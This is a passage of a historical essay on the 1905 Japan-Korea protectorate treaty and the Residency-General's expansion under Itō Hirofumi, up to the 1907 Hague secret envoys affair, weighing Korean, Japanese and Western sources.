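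The *Daehan Maeil Sinbo*, a Seoul newspaper with a British editor, Ernest Bethell, published a Korean account on 23 December in its editorial *Follow-up Report on the Korea-Japan Treaty* (1905). The editorial answered a version that the Japanese legation had given to a Tokyo newspaper. According to the legation, Pak had sealed the treaty in front of all the ministers. The editorial replied that Han was probably not there, because the Japanese had detained him by then.

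Han could have walked out and fainted before the Japanese detained him. Duus's story is harder to reconcile with Lew's, because Han cannot have both walked out of the chamber and been dragged out of it. Duus describes Han as he appeared to Hayashi, who had good reason to remember a collapse rather than an arrest. But the *Daehan Maeil Sinbo* was not neutral either. In September the finance minister had told the Japanese legation that Gojong was paying Bethell to print attacks on Japan.

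The treaty also needed the foreign ministry's seal, which was not at the palace. In the legation's version, Pak sent for it, but its keeper was away from his post, and everyone waited two hours. The *Daehan Maeil Sinbo* said its investigation had found a different story. It reported that a junior Japanese diplomat named Numano had spent the whole day at the foreign ministry, although he had no business there. Pak had told the keeper that morning to give the seal to nobody and to destroy it if anyone asked for it. When the Japanese made Pak telephone for the seal, the official on duty refused. Shiokawa, an interpreter for the Japanese, then arrived with military police, Numano showed them where the seal was, and they took it to the palace.

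This story is more convincing than the legation's account of an absent clerk because it is detailed and names the Japanese involved. It also fits Pak's answer to Itō, since a minister who wanted to sign would hardly have ordered his own seal destroyed. But the editorial does not dispute that Pak himself pressed the seal on the treaty. Lew, however, writes that the Japanese pressed it, and Kim also writes that the seal was "snatched and pressed" on the document.

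These accounts agree that Japanese troops were at the palace and that Itō, an envoy officially on a courtesy visit, ran a meeting of the Korean cabinet with a general beside him. They also agree that the Korean prime minister, Han, opposed the treaty to the end and took no part in concluding it, and that the seal came from outside the palace. How Han left the meeting, who took the seal and who pressed it remain in dispute.

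Gojong's position is also disputed. According to the Japanese record, he ordered a compromise and finally consented. Two other accounts, which Duus notes are supported by foreigners' letters, suggest that he did not. In letters to foreign heads of state in June 1906, Gojong called the treaty forced and void. Eo Dam also describes the treaty as forced on Korea, but claims that the emperor was privately rather relieved, because Korea had long lived under Chinese supervision, the war might have destroyed it altogether, and giving up its diplomacy seemed a small sacrifice for survival. Eo says that only Gojong's closest attendants knew this. Fujimura shows that Eo was close to the Japanese garrison, so his claim is weak evidence. Gojong may have been relieved to keep his throne and still have wanted to undo the treaty.

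### The five articles

The English text in "The World and Japan" Database's *Convention between Japan and Korea, 1905* (1905) has a preamble and five articles, followed by the names of Hayashi and Pak. Neither emperor's name appears among the signatories. This absence and the use of force are among the issues in later arguments over whether the treaty was valid.

Article I gave the Foreign Office in Tokyo "control and direction" of Korea's foreign relations. Japanese diplomats and consuls would look after Koreans and their interests abroad, so Korea no longer needed legations of its own. The foreign legations in Seoul closed one after another once Japan announced the treaty.

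Under Article II, Japan would carry out Korea's existing treaties with other countries, and Korea would make no new international agreement except through Japan. Previously, Korea had only needed to consult Japan before making one.

Article III created the post of Resident-General and gave its holder the right to see the emperor in private. Japan could also station subordinate officials, called Residents, in the open ports and wherever else it thought necessary. The Residents took over the powers of the Japanese consuls and also had to do whatever was needed to carry out the treaty in full.

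Article IV kept earlier agreements between the two countries in force unless they conflicted with the treaty. This preserved Japan's right under the February 1904 Protocol to advise on administration, and the powers of its financial adviser. The Protocol had also guaranteed Korea's independence, which the new treaty does not mention. It is hard to say what could be left of that guarantee once Japan controlled Korea's foreign relations. In Article V Japan undertook to maintain the "welfare and dignity" of the Korean imperial house.

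Itō had told Gojong that the draft could not be changed, but he accepted three additions on the night of the 17th. According to Kubo, Gwon asked for Article V, Gojong wanted a limit on how long the treaty would last, and Yi Wan-yong wanted a limit on the Resident-General's powers.

Yi had proposed a plain statement that Japan would not interfere in Korea's internal affairs. Itō avoided this and agreed instead that the Resident-General would live in Seoul *moppara* to manage diplomatic matters. The Japanese word normally means "solely", though it can also mean, more loosely, "chiefly". Even in the stricter sense, it described why the Resident-General would live there and did not forbid him to do anything.

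The English text is weaker still. It says the Resident-General is to reside in Seoul "primarily" for diplomatic affairs, which leaves room for other work. The Directory and Chronicle's *Treaty between Japan and Corea* (1909), from a reference book of the period, has "chiefly". The two men had signed the treaty only in Japanese and Korean, and the published English version names no translator, but foreign governments read the English version. The Japanese legation in Washington sent it to the American government on 23 November, and the U.S. State Department's *Agreement between the Governments of Japan and Korea* (1905) reproduces it with "primarily" in Article III. Japan had therefore told Washington that its representative might do more than manage diplomacy, while Yi Wan-yong could believe that he had obtained a promise to the contrary.

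Gojong's time limit had a similar weakness. In the official English text, the treaty was to serve until "it is recognized that Corea has attained national strength", with no indication of who would decide this or how. In the Japanese version, the two governments are the subject of the sentence, which might mean that both had to agree, but neither version set a test or a review date. In practice the treaty would last until Japan was satisfied. Korea could not take a disagreement to another country, because Article II allowed it to deal with other countries only through Japan.

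In a declaration sent to Washington with the treaty, Japan described the measures taken in Korea so far as "purely advisory", although it had taken over the country's posts and telegraphs in April. Japan also said that the Korean government agreed on the "absolute necessity" of the new arrangement, but six days earlier the Korean prime minister had told Itō that he would rather resign. Japan ended the declaration by promising to respect the other powers' treaties and their commercial interests in Korea.

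### The first protests

On 20 November the *Hwangseong Sinmun*, the daily that had led the campaign against the wasteland scheme, reported how the treaty had come about. In an editorial titled roughly "Today we cry out and weep", its chief writer, Jang Ji-yeon, recalled that officials and ordinary people had welcomed Itō all the way from Incheon to the capital, thinking he was coming to advise on strengthening Korea's independence. Jang called the ministers lower than pigs and dogs, and accused them of selling the country out of fear of empty threats.

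Two days later someone threw a stone at Itō's train and broke a window, and a splinter of glass grazed his face. Military police arrested four men and concluded that they had been drunk and had not known who was on board. When Itō took leave of Emperor Gojong on 28 November, Gojong assumed that opponents of the treaty had carried out the attack. He promised severe punishment and asked Itō to come back and help reform the government. Kubo notes that Itō did not correct him. The same day, Itō told Japanese residents that he had not hesitated to carry out the treaty but felt deep pity for the Koreans. He asked the residents not to insult or cheat them, because the other powers were watching.

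Senior officials protested to Gojong, hoping he could still cancel the treaty. On 26 November Jo Byeong-se, a former head of the government, and 68 others began petitioning at the palace. Gojong tried to persuade them to stop, but they continued. Min Yeong-hwan joined the campaign and, when the emperor would not yield, sat for three days in the courtyard of the high court asking for punishment. Eo Dam, who was on duty there, places the scene in the bitter cold of December, but Min took his own life early on 30 November.

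Min left letters to the emperor, Hayashi, the other foreign envoys and the Korean people. Fujimura prints the letter to the people, in which Min asked his countrymen to study, strengthen their resolve and win back their freedom. According to Eo, the letter to Gojong was so harsh that Min's family never delivered it. A crowd gathered outside the house before dawn, and a few hours later General Hasegawa rode past angry people in the streets to offer his condolences. Jo killed himself soon afterwards, as did more than a dozen others.

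Japanese officials in Seoul and Tokyo disagreed about whether the Korean court should honour the dead. Hayashi and Hasegawa accepted state funerals and posthumous titles because they hoped to calm the public. Katsura, who was also acting as foreign minister, objected that the court was rewarding people for opposing the treaty. On 7 December he instructed Hayashi to make the court issue an edict against such conduct.

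Koreans called the ministers they blamed for the treaty the "five traitors of Eulsa", after the traditional name for the year 1905. The usual list includes Pak, who had told Itō that he refused, and leaves out Yi Ha-yeong, who had given way. Pak's signature on the treaty probably mattered more to the public than anything he had said in the palace. Duus's list has Yi Ha-yeong in place of Pak.

He was also the first to gain from it, replacing Han as prime minister on 28 November. On 6 December a Korean soldier tried to shoot him as he entered the palace. Someone burned down Yi Ji-yong's house before the end of the year. Attackers wounded Gwon in 1907 and Yi Wan-yong, much more seriously, in 1909. After the annexation Japan made Yi Ji-yong a count.

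## The cabinet's business: how the Residency-General moved from diplomacy to reform

The Residency-General opened in Seoul on 1 February 1906, the day the Japanese legation closed. In January, Japan's foreign minister had told foreign governments that their consuls in Korea would take local business to the Residency-General instead of directly to the Korean government, as Wilson (1906), in *Chargé Wilson to the Secretary of State*, reported from the American legation in Tokyo.

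The 1905 treaty gave Japan control of Korea's foreign relations but gave the Resident-General no authority over Korea's schools, roads or budget. "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement between Japan and Korea, 1907* (1907), dated 24 July 1907, was the first text to give him that authority. In it, Korea undertook to "act under the guidance of the Resident-General in respect to reforms in administration". By then Itō had been guiding Korea's ministers for sixteen months.

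### The statute

Japan wrote the rules of the Residency-General without Korea's involvement. An imperial ordinance of November 1905 created it and, according to the Directory and Chronicle, left the legation to do the new office's work for the time being. A full statute followed in December, also as an imperial ordinance, so it needed no vote in the Japanese parliament.

Ōno, Kashiwabara and Saitō's history of the office's organisation, *統監府・朝鮮総督府の組織変遷について*, shows how much authority the statute could give the Resident-General. Under Article 3 he supervised all the government business that Japanese officials carried out in Korea on the basis of the treaty, and took over any supervision that Japanese officials had previously exercised there. Although the article on its face covered only Japanese officials, they already ran Korea's posts and telegraphs and advised its finance ministry and its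 police, so each new Japanese appointment widened the Resident-General's authority.

The Resident-General could also require the Korean government to carry out its treaty obligations in administrative matters. In an emergency, he could give the order directly to Korean local officials and inform their government afterwards. He could issue ordinances with penalties of up to a year in prison or a fine of 200 yen. Korean courts still tried Koreans, so these ordinances mainly affected Japanese residents.

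The statute originally provided for a director-general, a head of agriculture, commerce and industry, and a head of police. An amendment added a head of foreign affairs only in March 1907, although foreign affairs were the treaty's stated reason for having a Resident-General.

Itō was president of the Privy Council, which advised the emperor on such ordinances, when he was appointed; JACAR's *Privy Council and Marquis Ito Hirofumi appointed as the Director* (1906) describes the appointment letter. He therefore presented the statute of his own future office to the council on 20 December 1905. Ōtori Keisuke, a councillor who had been Japan's minister in Seoul when the war with China began in 1894, remarked that Article 3 seemed to include Korea's internal government and asked how far it went.

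Itō said he would rather not explain. He told the council that the article was a machine for carrying out high policy, that it would be hard to limit now, and that the council should leave the matter to the government. Ōtori agreed that it was better not to fix the article's scope.

This exchange is the best evidence that the vagueness was deliberate. Only a month earlier, Itō had offered Yi Wan-yong the word *moppara* ("solely") as a limit on the Resident-General's work. In Tokyo, with no Koreans present, he declined to say that the word meant anything. Ōno and colleagues attribute much of the vagueness to Itō's personal standing, and the council would probably have pressed a less eminent man harder.

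### A civilian in command of troops

Article 4 of the statute let the Resident-General order the commander of the Korea Garrison Army to use force when he thought it necessary for peace and order in Korea. This was an unusual power for a civilian, because Japan's army normally took its orders from the emperor through its own chiefs.

It also made it harder to settle who would stand in for Itō. The statute let him choose either the garrison commander or the director-general. Itō told the Privy Council that an official of the director-general's rank could hardly give orders to a general with two divisions. Itō was still in Japan when the Residency-General opened, and General Hasegawa, the garrison commander, presided as acting Resident-General. Itō reached Seoul on 2 March.

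This power put a politician above the army in Korea, where the garrison had been posting its own laws and trying civilians since 1904. It also meant that the man who advised the Korean ministers could call out the troops. Itō seems to have enjoyed his odd position. At a garden party in Tokyo in December 1906, he pointed to his sword and told an American guest that he was "half-military now".

### The advisers and the bureaux

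Korea had hired Japanese advisers under the agreement of August 1904 and paid them. The statute also put them under the supervision of the Resident-General, Itō, so the advisers whom Korean ministers consulted were now his subordinates. JACAR's glossary entry on the Resident-General lists this supervision among the provisions that took the office beyond diplomacy.

By 1907 Durham Stevens, the American whom Korea had hired to advise its foreign ministry, was both adviser to the Korean Council of State and counsellor to the Resident-General. The staff of Megata, the financial adviser who was reforming the currency, became an agency of the Residency-General in March 1907. The number of Japanese officers in the Korean police rose from 109 in 1905 to 667 in 1906.

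Japan also placed several separate agencies under the Resident-General, each with its own ordinance. The ones below, from a list by Ōno and colleagues, date from before the 1907 agreement.

| Ordinance | Agency under the Resident-General |
|---|---|
| December 1905 | Posts, telegraphs and telephones |
| April 1906 | Model farm |
| June 1906 | Law court |
| June 1906 | Railways |
| March 1907 | Audit of finances |
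| March 1907 | Weather stations |
| March 1907 | Forestry |

In April 1907 the Residency-General finally put its division of labour in writing. One section handled local administration, education, religion, family registers, banking and public works. Another dealt with police, courts and prisons. The foreign affairs department had two sections, one of them for dealings with the Korean government. Together these duties resembled those of a small national government, three months before any agreement gave the office that role.

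The agencies did not always act together. Nagashima's *「内政」化する日韓の「外交」* follows the letters between them and the Korean ministries. He wrote for a study group of Shimane Prefecture, which claims the islets that Japan calls Takeshima and Korea calls Dokdo, and he wants to show that Korea could still have protested about them after 1905. That aim affects his conclusions, but the letters are informative regardless of one's view on the islets.

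The communications bureau was the most independent of the agencies. Its head, Ikeda Jūzaburō, came from the Japanese communications ministry, which also supplied his budget. He spent about half of each year in Tokyo, where he answered for that budget in the Japanese parliament. Korea's post offices depended on this money, but Korea had no parliament to debate it. From May 1906 the post offices also handled the Korean treasury's receipts, which tied them to the tax collection that Megata's staff supervised.

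In the countryside the bureau relied on 328 temporary post offices, run by local Korean headmen for twenty won a month. In February 1906 Korea's high court was holding one of these headmen, U Pil-gyu of Pyeongchang in the eastern province of Gangwon, apparently on suspicion of links with a Righteous Army leader. Ikeda wrote to the justice minister, Yi Ha-yeong, asking why U was in custody and why nobody had warned the bureau. A week later he wrote again, insisting that from then on Korean courts give notice before arresting anyone who worked for the posts. Newspapers reported U's release in March.

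Nagashima treats the case as a Japanese office protecting a Korean official, and U may well have been grateful. But it also shows how internal control grew out of the communications agreement of April 1905, which concerned letters, wires and buildings. Within a year, the Japanese head of the posts was asking the Korean justice minister to account for an arrest and to instruct his judges.

Some of the work was diplomatic. After a killing among Koreans in Hawaii in December 1905, the Japanese consulate in Honolulu petitioned the governor through a lawyer and obtained lighter sentences for two of the five accused. The Korean government sent its thanks. Nagashima concludes from such cases, and from the thick files of letters, that the protectorate strengthened communication between the two governments. They did exchange more letters and were in closer contact, but having to answer several Japanese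 bureaux about its own courts and counties hardly gave a Korean ministry more power to object.

### Advice and the council of ministers

Itō could cite the February 1904 Protocol as a treaty that covered domestic affairs. In it, Korea had promised to "adopt the advice" of Japan on administration, and Article IV of the 1905 treaty kept that promise in force. A Japanese lawyer could argue that the 1905 treaty limited the reason for the Resident-General's presence in Seoul, but that the Protocol separately obliged Korea to take his government's advice.

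The statute fits this argument. Its clause on Korea's treaty obligations in matters of administration must refer to obligations created by some treaty, and the Protocol is the most obvious candidate. But the clause names no treaty, and when Ōtori gave Itō a clear chance to cite the Protocol, Itō talked about policy instead. Itō could have relied on the advice clause, and it probably made the later council easier to defend, but he does not seem to have thought he needed a precise legal ground before he began.

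On 13 March 1906, eleven days after his arrival, Itō called the Korean ministers to the first meeting of a council on the improvement of government. Pak Je-sun, now prime minister, led a cabinet that still included most of the men who had answered Itō's questions in November. The council met repeatedly after that, with Itō in the chair, and discussed loans, schools, roads, police and land.

No treaty created this council, and it had no legal power to issue orders. Korean ministers took its decisions back to their own offices and issued them as Korean measures, in proper form and with the emperor's approval where the law required it. This arrangement let Itō settle a policy with all the ministers together before Gojong had heard of it, and each measure then appeared to be the work of the Korean government.

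The council also made it hard for the ministers to refuse Itō. The army minister or the education minister could disagree with him, and sometimes did. But during the wasteland dispute of 1904, ministers had returned the Japanese application and let the crowds in the street put pressure on Japan. They could no longer do this in the council, because Itō, who commanded the garrison, discussed matters with them as a colleague instead of submitting an application they could return.

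### The loan of 1906

The council's first major business was finance. Itō proposed that Korea borrow ten million yen from the Industrial Bank of Japan at 6.5 per cent, with its customs revenue as security. This was more than the Korean government's expected revenue for the year. Korea took half the loan at first and spent it on roads, waterworks, schools, a hospital and rural banks.

A poor government with no credit can reasonably borrow for roads and clean water, and Itō could say that he had brought Korea capital it would have struggled to find elsewhere. But the lender, the adviser who supervised Korea's finances and the chairman who proposed the loan were all Japanese. Nobody present had the job of asking whether Korea could get better terms, or whether a waterworks in a port full of Japanese merchants should come first.

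The interest also gave Japan a lasting reason to supervise the budget, since a lender may fairly ask how the borrower will repay.

In February 1907 a group in Daegu called on the public to pay off the national debt, by then about thirteen million won, and asked men to give up tobacco for three months and donate what they saved. The *Daehan Maeil Sinbo* and the *Hwangseong Sinmun* published the appeal and the names of donors. Women sent in rings and hairpins. The campaign never came near its target, but its organisers understood the loan better than the loan's defenders did, because they believed Korea would not get rid of Japanese advisers if it could not repay Japan.

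### The palace gates

Itō could not control the Korean court through the council. The court had its own ministry, land and income, and Nagashima describes its finances as a black box even to the Korean cabinet. When the communications bureau asked for certain land and buildings, the Korean government refused, saying that they belonged to the palace and the cabinet could not give them away. Gojong could also receive visitors, pay agents and, as in June 1906, send letters to foreign heads of state without telling his ministers.

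In July Itō moved to control who could see the emperor. He complained that people at court were encouraging the Righteous Armies. Police under the Japanese adviser Maruyama Shigetoshi took charge of the palace gates, and new rules required visitors to carry a pass. The stated reason was to keep order in the palace, which was known for its fortune-tellers, favourites and sellers of offices. Private diplomacy was the emperor's one remaining resource, and his guests now had to go through a Japanese checkpoint to see him.

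An anecdote in *In Korea with Marquis Ito* (Ladd, 1908) shows the system at work, although Ladd meant it to show something else. According to Ladd, a well-known American Christian drew some four thousand people to his first address in Seoul, and Korean officials told him that the emperor wished to see him. When they learned that he had applied through the proper Japanese official, they returned to say that the emperor was unwell. Meanwhile, the Japanese official was writing out the permit, and the audience took place. In the waiting room, the minister of the household waited until nobody was looking, then put his hand on his heart and appealed to the American for his country's sympathy against Japanese oppression.

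Ladd offers this as an example of Korean intrigue, but it also shows that a cabinet-rank official could not speak freely to a guest in his own emperor's palace.

Gojong still had some outside contact despite the gates. He received Itō in March, June and November 1906, and foreign consuls on his birthday in September. In November he sent Yi Ji-yong to Tokyo, where Itō was rumoured to be about to lose his post, and Yi reportedly said that Gojong did not want Itō to leave. Yi was one of the "five traitors", so he may have shaped the message himself. Gojong may also have wanted Itō to stay because he expected the successor to be a general.

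### Egypt and "my own land"

Itō had a foreign example in mind. Lone (1991), in *The Japanese Annexation of Korea 1910*, argues that Japan copied Britain's discreet civilian control of Egypt to soften Korean hostility and keep Western sympathy. Japan could have used direct force, but that was expensive, and it depended on London, New York and Paris for capital. Talk of Asian brotherhood alarmed Europeans and did not persuade Koreans, who remembered the Japanese invasion of the 1590s. The remaining option was to improve Korea visibly, and Lone thinks Japan had to do so quickly.

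Lord Cromer dominated Egypt from 1883 to 1907, though his only title was agent and consul-general. Egyptian ministers signed the decrees, but British advisers sat in the ministries, and in 1884 the British government made it plain that ministers who would not follow British advice must give up their office. Cromer's admirers pointed to balanced budgets and irrigation works. The precedent was attractive to a Japanese statesman who wanted control without the burdens of annexation, and it was hard for the British to criticise.

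Korea differed from Egypt in its settlers. Few Britons went to Egypt to farm, but about 42,000 Japanese lived in Korea at the end of 1905 and about 98,000 two years later, and many of them wanted land, shops and contracts. Cromer could present himself as standing between Egyptian peasants and their own pashas, whereas Itō had to stand between Koreans and his own countrymen, who had newspapers in Seoul and friends in the Japanese parliament. Lone notes that in 1908 the Residency-General repeatedly banned one of these papers, the *Keijō Nippō*, for attacking Itō's policy. Another settler paper remarked that year that Japanese arriving in Korea saw no difference between a protectorate and a colony.

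George Trumbull Ladd, an American philosopher who spent the winter of 1906–07 lecturing in Japan, recorded Itō's account of his aims at length in a book. "I am expecting to see you in my own land, which is now Korea," Itō told him at a garden party. At a private meeting in Kyoto some months later, Itō said that in home policy he was now a Korean himself. He said he cared about the welfare of a people whose rulers had governed them badly for a very long time. He even sympathised with their wish for independence, he said, and would have thought less of them without it.

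He would not tolerate Koreans who plotted with foreigners against Japan. He also opposed Japanese who joined in selfish schemes, and he wanted to avoid repeating the mistakes Japan had made in Korea after its war with China.

There is no good reason to think Itō was lying about all of this. He had asked Japanese residents not to cheat Koreans in November 1905, when he had nothing to gain from Ladd. But his sympathy for independence committed him to very little. He accepted that Koreans might properly wish for it, but he would decide what was good for them in the meantime. On this view, any Korean who sought outside help to gain independence was an intriguer. Since the 1905 treaty had closed every regular route to other governments, nearly all Korean diplomacy now counted as intrigue.

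### Ladd's defence and the annual reports

Itō invited Ladd to Korea because he thought an American of standing might help with the complaints of Japanese injustice that American missionaries were sending home. Itō said he often learned of these complaints only after they had appeared in print abroad. Ladd insisted that he was free to form his own opinion, but he also wrote that his visit was to be "in full accord" with the aim of the Residency-General, which included convincing reasonable foreigners of its good intentions.

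Ladd arrived in late March 1907 as Itō's guest and stayed about two months. He had meant to read about Korea first but found no time, and later decided this was perhaps an advantage. Stevens helped him with the historical half of his book, Itō's private secretary translated the official documents, and Zumoto, the editor of the *Seoul Press*, escorted him from Japan and supplied information on many subjects. In his preface, Ladd did not deny the book's "apologetic character".

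The book is still useful, because Ladd had access to Itō that no critic had and recorded details that do not help his case. Its weakness as a judgment of the protectorate is that Ladd could check Korean complaints almost only through the office they were about.

The Residency-General made the same argument in its own name in its *Annual report for ... on reforms and progress in Korea*, an English-language series for foreign readers. *Korea, Chosen, and Tyosen reports* (Wetherall 2007) lists the first volume, for 1907, as a 140-page book that appeared in December 1908. The new colonial government published the third in December 1910, after annexation, with the title hardly altered. The series could continue after the Korean state was abolished, so it was never measuring progress toward that state's independence. That was the one kind of progress it ought to have measured, because under the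 1905 treaty the protectorate was to end when Korea had attained "national strength".

### Schools, roads, land and settlers

Ladd's first stop was a school in Busan with 170 pupils and both Korean and Japanese teachers. The staff had put up a timetable on the wall for him, which began with the Chinese classics and ended with English, Korean law and international law. Pupils learned Korean history from the age of ten and Japanese from about fourteen. Ladd did not see a lesson, because the children were on their way to the station to wave to a Korean prince.

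This was a respectable curriculum, and it does not look like an attempt to make Korean children Japanese. That is harder to say of the government's new ordinary schools, where an ordinance of August 1906 made Japanese compulsory from the first year, with as many weekly hours as Korean. Many parents distrusted these schools. In the same years Koreans and missionaries founded private schools in far greater numbers, so modern education does not seem to have depended on the Residency-General.

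Although Ladd sympathised with the Residency-General, his account of the roads supports its critics. He travelled by train from Busan to Seoul a year after Itō had started work, and saw no proper roads, only rough paths that a pony could barely manage. But a year is too short to judge a road programme, and Korea plainly needed roads. The first modern roads that the government planned with the loan ran from ports and railway towns to the interior: Mokpo to Gwangju, Gunsan to Jeonju, Jinnampo to Pyongyang, and Daegu to the east coast. They passed through some of the best rice country in Korea. They benefited farmers with rice to sell, the Japanese merchants who shipped it, and the landlords who were buying the fields.

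The civilizing argument is weakest on land. Korea's treaties had let foreigners own land only in and near the open ports, though Japanese buyers farther inland got round this with mortgages and Korean front men. In October 1906 the Korean government, at Itō's prompting, issued rules under which local officials would certify sales of land and houses, including sales to foreigners. Clear title protects any honest buyer, Korean or Japanese, but the rules also legalised much of what Korea had refused to grant Nagamori two years earlier. This time no crowd gathered to protest, because there was no single demand to oppose.

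At Daejeon, Ladd admired broad rice fields whose owners included Count Kabayama and the son of Marquis Nabeshima. Itō had first invited Ladd to Korea at the marquis's garden party. Ladd thought that Japanese smallholders along the railway were giving Koreans "object-lessons in improved agriculture", and Zumoto told him that the two peoples would in time merge. Ladd does not say who had farmed those fields before, or on what terms they farmed them now.

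The terms for the timber business along the Yalu and Tumen rivers, where Japan and Russia had quarrelled over the forests in 1903, were more even, at least on paper. In *Ambassador Wright to the Secretary of State*, the American ambassador in Tokyo described the 1907 Japanese law that governed the enterprise. The Japanese and Korean governments were each to provide half of the 1.2 million yen in capital and share profits and losses in proportion. Japan could advance Korea's half if necessary. Korea therefore stood to earn something from its own timber, but it might have to borrow from Japan to do so, and a Japanese agency ran the business.

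Two Western writers argued against the Residency-General in widely read books. Homer Hulbert, an American teacher who had edited *The Korea Review*, published *The Passing of Korea* in 1906. He had once hoped for good things from Japan and did not deny that the Korean government was corrupt. But he complained that Japanese took land and property from Koreans at a fraction of its value, and that Koreans could not expect to win in any court. Frederick McKenzie, a correspondent for the London *Daily Mail*, published *The Tragedy of Korea* in 1908. He credited Itō with better intentions than the soldiers and settlers around him, but thought the whole system was leading to Korea's absorption by Japan.

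Both men had their sympathies. Hulbert had carried a letter to Washington for Gojong in 1905, and Ladd thought, with some justice, that such critics repeated Korean stories without checking them. But concern for the alliance with Japan, as well as pressure from the Korean side, affected what the British public read. Lone records from British Foreign Office papers that the *Daily Mail* held back a telegram from McKenzie for the alliance's sake in September 1907.

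Ladd, who defended the Residency-General, asked whether Itō meant well and whether Korea needed reform, and had decent evidence that both were true. Its critics Hulbert and McKenzie asked what happened to a Korean whose field a Japanese settler wanted. The Residency-General could have met their complaint only by giving Koreans a way to refuse, through a court, an assembly or a cabinet. It built schools and surveyed roads, but in its first year and a half it weakened the few ways to refuse that they already had.

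Pak Je-sun, attacked in the press and by would-be assassins, resigned as head of the government in May 1907. Itō wanted Yi Wan-yong to succeed him. No agreement yet gave Itō a say in the appointment, but Gojong, who had appointed and dismissed ministers for more than thirty years, gave way. Yi had accepted the 1905 treaty more readily than most of his colleagues, though he had asked Itō to limit the Resident-General's powers. In June a new ordinance turned the old State Council into a cabinet on the Japanese pattern and strengthened the prime minister's position against the throne.

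## The throne and lawmaking: the Hague mission, the abdication and the 1907 agreement

On 25 June 1907, about a month after Yi Wan-yong's cabinet took office, three Koreans arrived at The Hague with credentials in Gojong's name. They wanted the Second Peace Conference, a meeting of some forty-five governments on the laws of war and the settlement of disputes, to hear Korea's case against the 1905 treaty. Gojong lost his throne less than four weeks later, and by 24 July Japan had a veto over every new Korean law.

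### Russia's invitation

At first, Korea had good reason to expect a seat at the conference. Russia was organising it, and in October 1905, before the protectorate existed, Russian diplomats told an agent of Gojong's that Korea would be welcome. In April 1906 Korea was still on Russia's list of 47 countries to invite. The historian Sungmin Han traces how Russia then changed its mind in *Japan's Response to Korea's Dispatch of Special Envoy*. A new foreign minister, Alexander Izvolsky, wanted good relations with Japan so that Russia could focus on Europe again. In June his envoy in Tokyo asked the Japanese whether Korea would take part. They said no, and in October the envoy assured them that Russia would not invite Korea.

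They did not entirely believe him. That autumn, Japanese diplomats in Rome and Washington found that Korea was still on the Russian list as a country that had not yet replied. Song Ji-ye's 2026 study of the quarrel over the Russian consul-general's permit, *을사보호조약의 효력을 둘러싼 논쟁* ("The Dispute over the Validity of the Eulsa Treaty"), also finds that Japan feared other powers might still decline to recognise the 1905 treaty. A Korean delegation at the conference would have looked very much like such a refusal, so the Japanese delegates' first instruction was to prevent Korea from asserting an independent status there.

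### The three envoys

Yi Sang-seol had been a senior official of the State Council, and Yi Jun a prosecutor at the high court. They left Korea in the spring of 1907 and set out from Vladivostok for St Petersburg on 21 May. Yi Wi-jong, a former secretary at Korea's legation in Russia, joined them in St Petersburg. Homer Hulbert, the American who had carried a letter to Washington for Gojong in 1905, left for Europe on 8 May to support them.

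How Gojong planned the mission is less clear. His aide-de-camp Eo Dam, in the memoirs that Fujimura edited, says that the emperor confided in Pak Je-sun, then prime minister, who told him to do whatever he thought best and to keep the details to himself. Gojong later complained to Eo that Pak had tricked him. Eo repeats a rumour that Pak was in league with the Residency-General and meant to let the emperor incriminate himself. Eo also says that Yi Yong-ik chose the envoys in Vladivostok, but Fujimura points out that Yi had died in February, before they got there, so the rumour about Pak may be unfounded too.

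According to Eo, the envoys were to argue that the emperor had never willed the 1905 treaty, and that Korea was still independent because its government still held its treaties with the other powers. The court took the second argument literally, and had moved the treaty documents into the palace and then hidden them in the French church in Seoul. The Japanese searched for them for more than a year. Eo thought the argument childish. It had some basis, since the 1905 treaty had left Korea's older treaties in force, but that treaty had also made Japan responsible for carrying them out, regardless of who held the documents.

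Japan knew about the mission more than a month before the envoys reached The Hague. On 19 May Itō, relying partly on information from the French consul in Seoul, telegraphed Tokyo that Gojong was sending Hulbert. Five days later a Japanese trade official in Vladivostok reported that Yi Jun and Yi Sang-seol had left, but nobody tried to stop them.

Han argues that Japan let the mission go ahead in order to use it. His best evidence dates from July, when Tsuzuki Keiroku, the head of the Japanese delegation, told Tokyo that he would not ask the envoys to stop campaigning even if he could. The foreign minister agreed and said that measures would follow in due course. The evidence from May is weaker, because Itō's telegram suggests that he was worried and wanted a quick agreement with France before the conference opened. Han also accepts that Japan could hardly have caught every agent Gojong might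 send, especially an American. It seems more likely that Itō exploited the mission than that he deliberately allowed it.

### At The Hague

On 27 June the envoys sent a written protest to the delegations other than Japan's. Katayama's study of Anglo-Japanese relations during the crisis, *ハーグ密使事件・第三次日韓協約をめぐる日英関係* (2009), summarises the protest's three charges: that Japan had taken over Korea's diplomacy without the emperor's consent, used armed force and disregarded Korean law. The envoys asked to be admitted as Korea's representatives and requested help in recovering Korea's rights.

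Aleksandr Nelidov, the Russian president of the conference, refused to see the Korean envoys on 29 June. The British, American and other delegations turned them away the next day, and the Dutch foreign minister did so on 1 July. All refused on the grounds that Korea no longer had the right to conduct diplomacy.

The envoys had come to dispute the treaty that took away Korea's control of its diplomacy, but the delegations would not hear them because of that treaty. The delegations acted for their governments, not as judges, and any government that voted to seat the Koreans would have been siding against Japan. Sir Ernest Satow, a British delegate and former minister in Tokyo, met the envoys only to tell them that he could do nothing.

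The press was friendlier. The envoys flew the Korean flag at their hotel, the De Jong, and took their case to reporters. The British journalist William T. Stead, who published a daily paper about the conference, the *Courrier de la Conférence*, printed their protest in full on 30 June and an interview with Yi Wi-jong on 5 July. Yi spoke English, French, German and Russian, and on 8 July he won over a roomful of foreign correspondents. In a lecture on the mission reported by London Korean Links (2007), Koen De Ceuster called the envoys "skilled spin doctors", quite unlike what people expected from a "hermit kingdom".

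Stead's support had limits. Tsuzuki informed Tokyo on 7 July that he had taken precautions against him, without saying what they were. Two days later, according to Japanese telegrams, Stead told a public meeting that he was sorry for the Koreans, but that they were mice under a cat's chin and nobody should make the cat angrier. He was trying to prevent an anti-Japanese resolution that the envoys wanted. Han guesses that the British and Russian governments had pressured Stead, as had his son, who admired the Anglo-Japanese alliance. The Japanese delegation knew the envoys' plans from day to day because Takaishi Shingorō, a reporter for the *Osaka Mainichi* who had found their hotel in half an hour, visited them regularly and passed on what he learned.

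Gojong then disowned the envoys. A cable of 8 July, printed in the Gisborne Times' *Peace Conference* (1907), reported that he had answered Itō's questions by calling their credentials forgeries, though he was also said to have paid their expenses. Historians still dispute whether the surviving credentials are genuine. There is much less doubt that Gojong sent the envoys, since Eo Dam says he heard it from the emperor. The denial undercut the envoys' claim to speak for Korea and did not help Gojong, whom Itō still held responsible.

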